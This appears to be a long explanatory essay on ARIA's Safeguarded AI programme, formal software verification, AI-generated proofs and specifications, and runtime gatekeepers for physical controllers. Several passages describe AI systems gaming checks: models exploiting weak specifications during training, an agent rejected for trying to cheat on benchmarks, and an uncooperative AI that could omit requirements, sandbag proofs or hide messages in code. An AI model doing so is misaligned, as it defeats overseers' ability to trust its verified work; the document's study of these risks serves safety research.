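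A grid operator, for example, would have used the tools to model the grid and set a limit on the risk of blackouts. The specially trained AI would then have designed a controller, with a proof for the gatekeeper to check.

Ammann recalls in the 2026 thesis that Dalrymple hoped such demonstrations would show that advanced AI can be worth using in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. Companies mostly sold access to powerful models through a general-purpose chat interface, where customers could ask for almost anything. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate a safer way to sell the same capability, as narrow products that had passed the gatekeeper. If that proved profitable, a government could require it without asking anyone to give up most of the benefits of AI.

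ARIA began with the tools, announcing a first call worth £3.5 million (ARIA, 2024). It eventually chose 22 projects for the theory alone. Six more teams, with backgrounds in economics, law, social science and philosophy, worked on ARIA's questions about how the technology should fit into society. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

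The machine-learning part was to cost £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget, and ARIA meant to give all of it to one non-profit organisation. It first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have had to meet high standards of governance and security. ARIA set the deadline for 1 October 2025.

### What ARIA stopped and what it started

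Nobody won the grant, and the £18 million went to the tools instead. Dalrymple describes the decision in an interview of 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to think he would probably reject every applicant, because he now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he mentioned this to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could. The chief executive agreed on a call. Dalrymple remembers that applications were close to closing, so the decision probably dates from around the October deadline, some weeks before ARIA explained it in public.

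In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the physical applications and replaced it with cybersecurity. It let the existing teams finish their first-phase projects and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress, but it did not open the larger call it had planned.

By the end of April, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years in charge and become its technical adviser. Dalrymple himself stopped the machine-learning work, and Ammann had helped run the programme from the start, so the handover does not explain the change of course.

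Ammann's new thesis followed in May 2026. It describes a programme with two parts, tools and applications, that runs until the end of 2027. When the thesis was published, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some to allocate for applications.

On 20 May ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects. ARIA wanted three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. A single "Red Team", at £2–3 million, would attack everything they built. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and in the last week the Blue Team studies the Red Team's report and picks a harder target. The Red Team may watch the work throughout, so it doesn't have to spend its attack week learning how the system works.

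One of the call's sample targets is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to computers remotely. The imagined attacker has no password but can send the server any bytes. A team could begin by verifying the code that reads incoming messages and handles logins. Later it could add the code that carries several sessions over one connection, and perhaps finish with a complete replacement for existing SSH servers. Each stage would be useful even if the team never reached the next, which suits a programme whose organisers cannot predict how good AI will be at proofs in a year.

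The first round closed on 1 July 2026. By October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than the call foresaw, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Even the smallest planned grants would use up the £20 million if all eight are Blue Teams, leaving nothing for a Red Team, and would total £19.5 million if one of the eight is the Red Team. Yet ARIA has kept the call open, so it has probably made smaller grants than it planned or found more money. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists a 31 October cut-off for the next round and a 30 November decision date, though ARIA reserves the right to fund nobody in a given round.

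### ARIA's reasons

ARIA's main reason is the speed of AI progress. Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five leading models was more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, also exceeded expectations. This is a good reason to cancel the machine-learning grant. Dei Vilkinsons, whose company HASH works on the programme, writes in a May 2026 post that the researchers no longer think they need to fine-tune leading models before anyone can use the mathematical tools.

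Fast progress is a weaker reason to drop the physical applications, since better AI should also make power grids easier to model. Dalrymple favours software because he expects AI to change society sooner than he once did, and engineers can build, test and correct software much faster than anything attached to a power station. He also sees a more urgent threat to grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires, while AI gives more people the means to attack them. His favourite idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect such connections. DARPA's HACMS project had already shown that verified software could resist serious attack, and its former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

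ARIA's second reason concerns access to dangerous AI. The original demonstrations assumed that developers might not make high-risk "dual-use" AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, openly available. ARIA now calls that hypothesis false. A grid operator who keeps an AI system behind a gatekeeper is protected from that system's mistakes, whatever other people do, but the gatekeeper doesn't stop a stranger from using a freely available model to attack the grid from outside. Open availability therefore makes gatekeepers less effective at containing dangerous AI, though a careful company can still use them to run its own AI safely. It also strengthens Omohundro's argument for protecting the things that AI agents act on.

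Third, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. She does not say what changed her mind, and few people would have called such agreement likely in 2024. The programme now aims instead for what she calls societal resilience, which means making software, hardware and infrastructure harder to break. A major advantage of this approach is that one country or company can start without waiting for the rest.

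### Which assumptions survive

ARIA no longer assumes that the tools need a specially trained model. It has also stopped relying on a successful demonstration to persuade governments to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Ammann still hopes to change what engineers and regulators believe is possible, but the programme no longer depends on their agreeing to one way of deploying AI.

Ammann has not given up on applications in the physical world. The thesis still names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials as eventual uses, and it raises the possibility of another applications call in 2027, though that would leave little time before the programme ends. When ARIA described the original applications track, it wrote that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". By that measure, the programme postponed its most important test when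 ARIA cancelled the track's second phase. The nine first-phase teams did some of the groundwork, and a later section considers their findings.

The cybersecurity call is a less demanding test of world models. It covers what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. Unlike the weather or a town's demand for water, a program and the machine it runs on were designed by people, and the program can receive only so many kinds of input. A complete description is therefore possible in principle. A verified SSH server would be valuable, but it would do little to answer doubts about whether sound models of the physical world are feasible.

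Even for software, the description has gaps. In its call, ARIA excludes phishing, wrongly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip that leaks secrets through its power consumption. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the trusted parts of a system may rest on false assumptions, so it pays a Red Team to attack software that already has a proof. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It bases the second figure on a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, 30 per cent of which is £1.5 trillion. But the benefit would be that large only if verified software replaced most of the world's vulnerable software. The eight projects cannot do this by themselves, so ARIA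 will judge them partly on adoption.

The programme's central assumption is still that people can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI. But AI systems that search for proofs on a huge scale will also find any flaw in the proof checker that lets a false proof through, so in its call ARIA invites teams to verify the checker itself.

The programme also relies on leading AI models doing roughly what people ask, even though the checker rejects bad proofs. Ammann wants AI agents to help write the world models and specifications too, and no checker can determine whether a specification leaves out something that people care about. An uncooperative AI could leave out an inconvenient requirement and then correctly prove that its program satisfies the specification. It could also deliberately fail at the most important proofs. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume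 that frontier models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

The change of course probably makes this assumption more important. Under the original plan, a non-profit chosen for its governance and security would have developed the specialised AI. Now the programme depends on models that commercial companies train for their own purposes. Dalrymple wants to bring those purposes closer to the programme's by releasing its tools as open source, so that the companies can use them to train better provers. That may well make future models better at formal reasoning, but it does not make them more likely to write an honest specification.

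### A pump controller passes through the tools

The tool plan has four parts: theory, infrastructure, human review and what Ammann calls sociotechnical integration. An imaginary controller for a town's water supply shows what each is for.

A water company asks a group of AI agents to write a controller for the pumps that fill a tank above a town. Firefighters need the tank to hold at least 200 cubic metres at all times. The town draws at most 300 cubic metres an hour, and each of the two pumps can deliver 400. If the main pump fails, the backup takes up to an hour to start. The first version begins pumping when the level falls to 600 cubic metres. If the main pump then fails, the tank still holds at least 600 − 300 = 300 cubic metres when the backup starts.

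**Theory.** Even this small system mixes several kinds of mathematics. The water level changes smoothly, but the pumps switch on and off. The company can estimate how often pumps fail, while the town's demand is a Knightian unknown that may take any value up to the limit. Engineers have good languages for each of these, such as differential equations for the water and Markov processes (models of random jumps between states) for the failures. Ammann wants a common foundation for combining these languages, and has bet on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Her most ambitious comparison for this foundation is the relational model of data that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, on which programmers later built the SQL database language.

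The foundation has to express the specification as well. Suppose that the company accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that the tank falls below 200. If the main pump fails once a year on average, and the backup fails to start on at most one in 1,000 of those occasions, the expected number of double failures is at most

1 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000 a year.

The chance of having at least one can't be higher than that, so the controller meets the specification.

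**Infrastructure.** The agents now try to improve the controller, each working on its own copy. To save electricity, one proves that pumping can wait until the level falls to 500, since an hour without a pump would still leave 200. Another finds from the records of a hot summer that the town can draw 380 cubic metres an hour. It corrects the model and proves that the original controller is still safe, with 600 − 380 = 220 left. Each change is fine by itself, but together they would leave only 500 − 380 = 120.

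Programmers' usual tools for merging changes compare lines of text, and might accept both changes because they affect different lines. Ammann wants a database that stores the model, the controller and the proofs as mathematical objects, and accepts a change only with a valid proof. It would refuse this merge and report which condition fails. The agents would then keep the corrected demand and raise the pumping level to at least 580. Because agents may propose changes far faster than people do, the database would recheck only what a change affects and run many checks in parallel.

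**Human review.** The proof is now valid, but the controller still has a serious weakness. The calculation assumes that the backup pump is just as reliable when the main pump has failed, yet a power cut stops both. An engineer might overlook this assumption among thousands of machine-written lines. HASH leads the work on interfaces that should draw attention to such assumptions, for instance by generating the case in which the power fails so that engineers can judge whether it can happen. The engineers could then install a diesel generator, or add power cuts to the model and accept a higher risk.

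Ammann hopes that interfaces of this kind will let a small team supervise a much larger number of agents. This is one of the least certain parts of the plan, because AI can generate as many counterexamples as anyone wants, but somebody still has to read them and know enough about waterworks to see which ones matter.

**Sociotechnical integration.** Somebody also has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. The fire brigade and the people who pay the water bills may disagree, and both may lack a precise figure. ARIA's social scientists and economists study how such groups can deliberate and how to combine their preferences into a specification that the groups regard as legitimate.

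The regulator needs some assurance that the proof concerns the program actually running in the pumping station, not a cleaned-up version in the company's files, but the company may not want to reveal the layout of its network to outsiders. Ammann suggests drawing on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it.

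### Results so far

ARIA's accounts of the programme do not yet describe a real controller that has gone through this process, and the tools are at different stages of development. The theory teams were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. By August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, which may mean only that their contracts had ended. The published work includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, on how to combine Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles down, so that certificates for the parts of a system yield one for the whole. This could be very useful for large systems if engineers can apply it to models of realistic size.

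Among the programme's applications, ARIA highlights the HASH team's work on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, and it is now working with industrial partners. These are useful preparations, but not evidence that a guarantee holds up in practice.

Such evidence is more likely to come first from cybersecurity. A team that started on schedule on 1 September would have finished one eight-week cycle by late October and would still have been building its second system in early December, so at most one round of attacks could have taken place by then. About six more rounds should fit before the projects end in November 2027. ARIA requires the teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to check what the teams proved and what they chose to leave out.

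## Software that carries a machine-checked proof

ARIA's cybersecurity projects are in the field where guaranteed safe AI can build on the most earlier work. Engineers proved important properties of working programs long before AI could help them, and their results give a fair idea of how much work such proofs take and how valuable they are.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls memory and what each program may access. A team at the Australian research group Data61 wrote it in about 10,000 lines of C and proved it functionally correct, meaning that for every input the code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. This rules out entire classes of bugs that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The team also proved that seL4 enforces access rights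 and can keep two programs on one machine from influencing each other.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, estimate that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine spent on improving the tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. The kernel is only slightly slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message instead of 206.

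The original proof assumed that the C compiler, which turns source code into machine code, worked correctly. The team later removed that assumption by proving that the machine code keeps the meaning of the C code. The proof still assumes that the hardware works as described.

Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, verified a compiler. CompCert translates the subset of C that the aviation industry uses, and its proof shows that the compiled code behaves as the source program specifies. The work took three person-years. Fisher and her co-authors suggest that seL4 needed more time partly because its specification is so much longer. A correct microkernel has no short definition like the one-sentence definition of a correct compiler.

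CompCert also shows where a verified program can still go wrong. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, either in a part that Leroy had not yet verified or in the model of the hardware. *DafnyCert* (2026), a paper on weak specifications, describes one gap in that model, which put no limit on the width of a number inside a PowerPC instruction. Regehr found no case of wrong output from the verified core in six years of processor time, although every other compiler tested had bugs in the equivalent parts.

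### What attackers could do to HACMS vehicles

HACMS, the DARPA project that encouraged ARIA to turn to software, tested verified code against attackers. They knew the design and had all the source code, but had no physical access to the vehicles. DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct.

At the start, a team of professional attackers had six weeks with each unmodified vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

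The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new code was free of memory errors, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motors. The attackers tried again for six weeks and failed.

In the second round, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided it in two. One side held the verified code, including the code for all communication with the ground, and the other held ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application. Boeing's engineers did the same on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. This time the attackers also received full administrator rights on the Linux side, as if they had already broken in. After six weeks they had not got out of the Linux side or disturbed the flight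 of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls were unaffected. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

In the last phase the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the helicopter out of its permitted area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether it was loaded by a disloyal mechanic or came preinstalled on a camera.

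Six weeks without a break-in is persuasive here because similar attackers had succeeded so easily before, and because the proofs explain why they now failed. By itself, it would mean little, for the statistical reasons given earlier. The divided computer is also a good model for containing AI, because the separation between its two sides doesn't depend on what runs on the Linux side, which could just as well be an AI agent.

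The proofs do not cover radio jamming or faulty chips, and they do not show that the helicopter flies safely. Andrew Dickson made a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander in the 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Engineers had verified that the lander's software would not fail through its own bugs, but software accounted for only about 20 per cent of the risk in past Mars missions, according to an analysis that Dickson cites.

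### A sorting program that returns nothing

A person or an AI can write the specification, but somebody still has to read it. An AI then proposes a program with a proof that it meets the specification. A small checker either accepts the proof or returns error messages, in which case the AI tries again.

Suppose that a programmer wants to sort lists of whole numbers and writes this specification:

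for every input, if i < j, then output[i] ≤ output[j].

An AI could submit a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. Nothing in an empty list can be out of order, so the proof would take one line and the checker would correctly accept it.

The programmer might add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns a row of zeros can still pass. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, [3, 1, 3] can still become [1, 1, 3]. The specification needs to require that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input, which leaves only one possible output for each list.

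*DafnyCert* calls a specification weak if two programs can both pass it but give different outputs for the same valid input, and strong if no such pair exists. A weak specification can be adequate, for example when a club sorts its members by age and doesn't care which of two 40-year-olds comes first. A strong specification can still omit something important, such as speed. The finished sorting specification would accept a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one, which could take 2.4 billion billion attempts for 20 different numbers. Because a strong specification constrains only the output, a hostile AI could also hide a message in the way it writes the program.

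The loop also depends on the checker. Max Tegmark writes in *Provably Safe AI* that a checker for one simple proof language fits into 350 lines of Python. Lean's checker is more complicated, and in August 2026 its developers dealt with flaws that could let a false proof through. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Lean's official checker verified this proof, so a flaw in that checker could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Con-leche also depends on the compiler that built it, so the team made a second version in another language, Rust. To get past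 both versions, a false proof would probably have to exploit a different bug in each.

### How well AI proves programs correct

AI has very quickly become good at writing programs with machine-checked proofs. The vericoding benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether a model can write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. The pass rate reported at its release was 27 per cent in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 of the benchmark's better-made Lean problems. With reasoning switched off and five attempts at each problem, the model solved 24.6 per cent. When it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 per cent within fifty. Since the same model produced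 all three results, low scores on such benchmarks may reflect the test conditions more than the model's ability.

Whole projects are harder than single functions. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write all the functions and prove all the specifications. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications and completed 27 projects, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5's failures were concentrated in a few projects, where many specifications depended on the same invariants (facts that stay true throughout a program's run), which the agent never found. If the failures had been scattered at random, it would have completed almost no projects, since each has 63 specifications on average. For 14 per cent of the specifications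 counted as unproved, the graders rejected GPT-5.5's work because it had tried to cheat.

Progress on real software has been faster than these scores suggest. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that language models still failed to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of corrections. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's rate of about 44,000 lines per person-year, they would have taken about 4,100 person-years. This comparison is generous to Claude, because machine-written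 proofs can be wordy and security properties are less demanding than full correctness. On the other hand, Claude was verifying existing code, which Fisher and colleagues had advised against in 2017 because it was so much harder than writing program and proof together.

Claude's proofs are about the compiled code, so nobody needs to trust a compiler. The security company Zellic is also working on proofs about compiled code, with its partner V12. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof that covers everything a small Linux program does from start to finish on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. Experts guided the AI models that helped to write the proof.

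### Why a theorem is easier to trust than a program

AI has gone further in pure mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to 18 October 2026 and its Lean version to the following day. The company released 722 mathematics papers that month, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. It also warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody has run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

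Few facts about software are as hard to prove as a conjecture that resisted mathematicians for 35 years, so the difficulty of the proofs is unlikely to hold up verification for long. But programs pose problems that theorems do not. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of the conjecture long before anyone proved it, whereas a new program needs a new specification, which is often long and perhaps familiar to only two or three people. Programmers also keep changing their code, and a change in one file can break proofs in many others. And a program calls on libraries and an operating system, so somebody has to describe those correctly too.

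The verified libraries show that Dickson was too pessimistic about software in predicting that AI would not be a major help before superintelligence. But the evidence from 2026 supports the other half of Dickson's objection, that modelling and specification are the hardest parts.

### AI writes proofs better than specifications

The most informative experiment is *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which added a formal specification and a verified solution to each of 500 real reports of problems in open-source Python software. Each problem had a known human fix. In one report, a user complains that a histogram is partly cut off. The specification requires that the box around the plotted points contain every point and that each side of the box touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could pass by returning an enormous box.

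Claude Opus 4.8 first worked without a specification, and 85.0 per cent of its fixes passed all the hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for inputs that the human fix handled correctly and the model's fix did not. Only 58.2 per cent of all the model's fixes passed this check too, so nearly a third of those that had passed the tests were faulty by this standard. (The paper's figure of about a quarter is a share of all 500 tasks.) The true share may be somewhat lower, because the auditors treated the human fix as correct even where the bug report might have allowed a different one.

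When Claude received a correct formal specification, its pass rate on the tests rose to 95.1 per cent, and nearly all of those solutions also passed verification. About three of the ten percentage points gained came from learning which part of the code to change. A careful specification in structured English was less reliable, because 97.8 per cent of the fixes passed the tests but only 80.0 per cent passed the audit.

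Writing its own specification first did not improve Claude's pass rate, which stayed between 83.8 and 85.6 per cent depending on the verification tool. Auditors examined specifications that Claude had written from the reports alone and accepted 56 per cent of them. The usual fault, in 42.5 per cent of cases, was that the specification was mostly right in what it covered but left out part of what the report asked for.

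A high rate of successful proofs can hide this problem. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, produced verified Rust programs as often with its own specifications as with correct ones. When the specification also had to cover the whole task, the model's success rate was 34 points lower with its own specifications than with correct ones. Training can make this worse, because rewarding a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for exploiting gaps in the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), models in training learned to write programs that returned a constant or did nothing when a weak specification allowed it.

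People make such mistakes too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verified systems have had the same kind of fault. Researchers studying three verified distributed systems disabled the protection against executing a request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. Another group found ten errors in the specifications of six verified systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass.

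### How to check a specification

The simplest check is for specifications that any program would satisfy because they assume something impossible about the input. *KaPilot* (2026), a tool for the Rust language, detects them by adding a requirement that no program should be able to meet. If verification still succeeds, the specification is worthless.

Testing a specification against known examples reveals subtler faults. A tester confirms that the specification accepts an input paired with its correct output, then changes the output and checks whether the specification rejects it. The first sorting specification correctly accepts [1, 2, 3] as the result for [3, 1, 2], but it also wrongly accepts an empty list. Lahiri reports that an automated version of this test caught the fault that the reviewers had missed in the shared-elements specification.

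Ma and colleagues also confirm that the original faulty code fails verification, then make small changes to the correct code and require nearly all the altered versions to fail too. AI auditors try to write an incorrect program that passes or a correct one that fails. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

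Many of these checks need a correct solution for comparison, which exists for an old bug but not for a program that nobody has written yet. For new software, the best source of information is usually the person who wants it. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. For two lists that both contain 2 twice, it might ask whether the answer should contain 2 once or twice. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it doesn't show that people could answer such questions well for a large system.

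None of this can prove that a specification matches what somebody wants, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The practical remedy is to prove short properties that many programs share. "Never writes outside its own memory" means the same for a video player as for a web server, so experts can examine the definition thoroughly and everyone can reuse it. Much of the near-term value of verified software will probably come from such properties. Proving them prevents many attacks but doesn't show that a program does its job.

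### Turning a neural network into a program

Besides having AI write programs, Tegmark wants to extract them from trained neural networks, as he and Ziming Liu did with the addition network described earlier. He expects that most of the trillion or so numbers in a large language model store facts, and that only a small part hold algorithms that would need proofs.

The published results are far from that scale. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the method in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) on 62 simple algorithmic tasks that a small recurrent network can learn. The method reduces the network's internal states to a finite list, then searches for a short formula that describes how the network moves between them. It recovered a working program for 32 of the tasks.

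Coding agents have since made the method less useful for tasks like addition, because once someone specifies the task, an agent can write the program and the proof directly. For a task nobody can specify, such as recognising a face, an extracted program might be easier to read than the network, but there would be no specification to prove it against. The method is most promising where people cannot say what the best behaviour is but can say what must never happen. For example, a network might learn to run a machine efficiently, and a proof about the extracted program could then show that the machine never exceeds a safe temperature.

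### What logic rules out

Steve Omohundro defended the whole approach in a 2024 reply to Dickson, arguing from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. Critics argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that such proofs will often be impossible.

The completeness theorem guarantees that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The first incompleteness theorem shows that if the axioms are consistent, cover basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, some truths about whole numbers cannot be proved from them. The two theorems are compatible because such a truth holds for the ordinary whole numbers but fails in some other structure that satisfies the same axioms.

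Omohundro's claim is therefore too strong. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory and opens a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. A real valve controller, however, has limited memory and must answer within a fixed time, so it can behave in only finitely many ways, and checking them all would amount to a proof. That proof might be far too long to write down. The completeness theorem puts no limit on a proof's length, and it does not establish whether the axioms describe the real machine.

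A gatekeeper can also work despite undecidability, because it can reject any program that arrives without a proof. Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The gatekeeper will reject some safe programs, but designers can reduce that loss by writing programs that are easy to prove safe. The HACMS researchers wrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language deliberately restricted so that it cannot express every computation. In five cases, the agents in *Vero* replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one without being told to. They proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

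Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a newer argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so random data has high complexity. Hasan considers records of an AI's input, its output and the rule it should follow, and proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

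this record complies with the rule, and its complexity is greater than n.

If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of these, then print the record. The record would then have a short description, which contradicts the statement.

Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the obstacle is proving that a record is complex, and a verifier only has to prove that it complies. Suppose that a car's record contains a camera image full of random noise and a command to brake at 7 metres per second squared, and that the rule requires at least 6. It may be impossible to prove how complex the image is, but proving compliance takes one comparison. Compliance is also provable for any other rule that a computer can check in a finite time. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to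 each output, which is close to what GS AI proposes. But if Hasan's conclusion were right, some of these proofs could not exist either.

Another objection is that verification may take too much computing time. Young reports a proof in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of an AI verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case quickly, though a proposed solution is quick to check. This is a serious obstacle to getting fast answers about arbitrary systems, but much less of one for people who choose what to build. Verification tools already depend on solving an NP-complete problem, which is to find values that make a logical formula true. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran old and new solvers on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 needed about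 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds.

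## Controllers for power grids, vehicles and other physical systems

Unlike a program, a power grid or a car depends on weather, wear and other people's behaviour, and engineers can determine the limits of these only by measuring them. However, engineers have a well-established way to run a controller they do not trust.

### A gatekeeper for a street's voltage

Suppose that an AI system controls the batteries on a street with many solar panels. The street's voltage may differ from its nominal value by at most 5 per cent in either direction. In a made-up world model, a deviation of x per cent becomes, one minute later,

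0.8x + u + w.

The grid's own equipment removes a fifth of any deviation each minute. The AI chooses u, the batteries' effect on the deviation. Sunshine and demand contribute a disturbance, w. The engineers assume that w stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but they treat it as Knightian uncertainty, which means they assign no probabilities to the values in that range.

The backup controller does not use the batteries, so u = 0. If the voltage deviates by at most 5 in either direction, its next deviation is at most 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 = 4.5. A voltage that starts within the limit therefore always stays within it under the backup controller.

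The gatekeeper lets the AI act for one minute if the voltage is certain to be within the limit at the end of that minute. This is enough because the backup can take over from any voltage within the limit. Suppose x is 4. If the AI proposes u = 1, the next deviation will be between 3.7 and 4.7, so the gatekeeper allows the action. If the AI proposes u = 2, the deviation could reach 3.2 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.7, so the gatekeeper rejects the action and runs the backup, which leaves a deviation of at most 3.7. The largest u the gatekeeper would accept here is 1.3.

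Many physical systems can enter states that are safe for the moment but make an accident unavoidable, as when a car is too close behind a lorry to stop in time. For these systems, the gatekeeper has to check further ahead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking at least two steps ahead, which leaves time to hand over control.

Some fighter aircraft already have a backup of this kind. When the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over and performs a predefined roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

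In the older form of the design, engineers have to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety after the AI's action. The gatekeeper checks the action and the sequence together. If both are safe, it stores the sequence and lets the action through. Otherwise it carries out the sequence it stored one step earlier. The backup can be a neural network too, because safety depends only on the sequence that the gatekeeper has already checked. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions.

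### How long permission should last

The AI on the street has permission for one minute at a time. Suppose it asks for two minutes instead, starting from x = 4 with u = 1. After the first minute, the deviation could be anywhere from 3.7 to 4.7. The gatekeeper has to allow for 4.7, so it can accept a second u of at most 0.74. If it waited a minute and measured the voltage, the limit on the second u would range from 0.74 for a deviation of 4.7 to 1.54 for a deviation of 3.7.

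Shorter permissions give the AI more freedom, but the gatekeeper has to finish each check sooner. If a check takes too long, the permission expires and the backup takes over, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

Dickson considers it a serious limitation that guarantees about the physical world may hold only for short periods. This matters little for the street's voltage, because the backup can correct any after-effects of a bad minute, but it matters more when harm builds up slowly. For example, an AI could keep the voltage within the limit all afternoon and still empty the batteries before the evening peak. To prevent this, the specification would have to require a minimum charge, and the gatekeeper would have to predict hours ahead, where its predictions are much less certain.

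### When the disturbance exceeds the model

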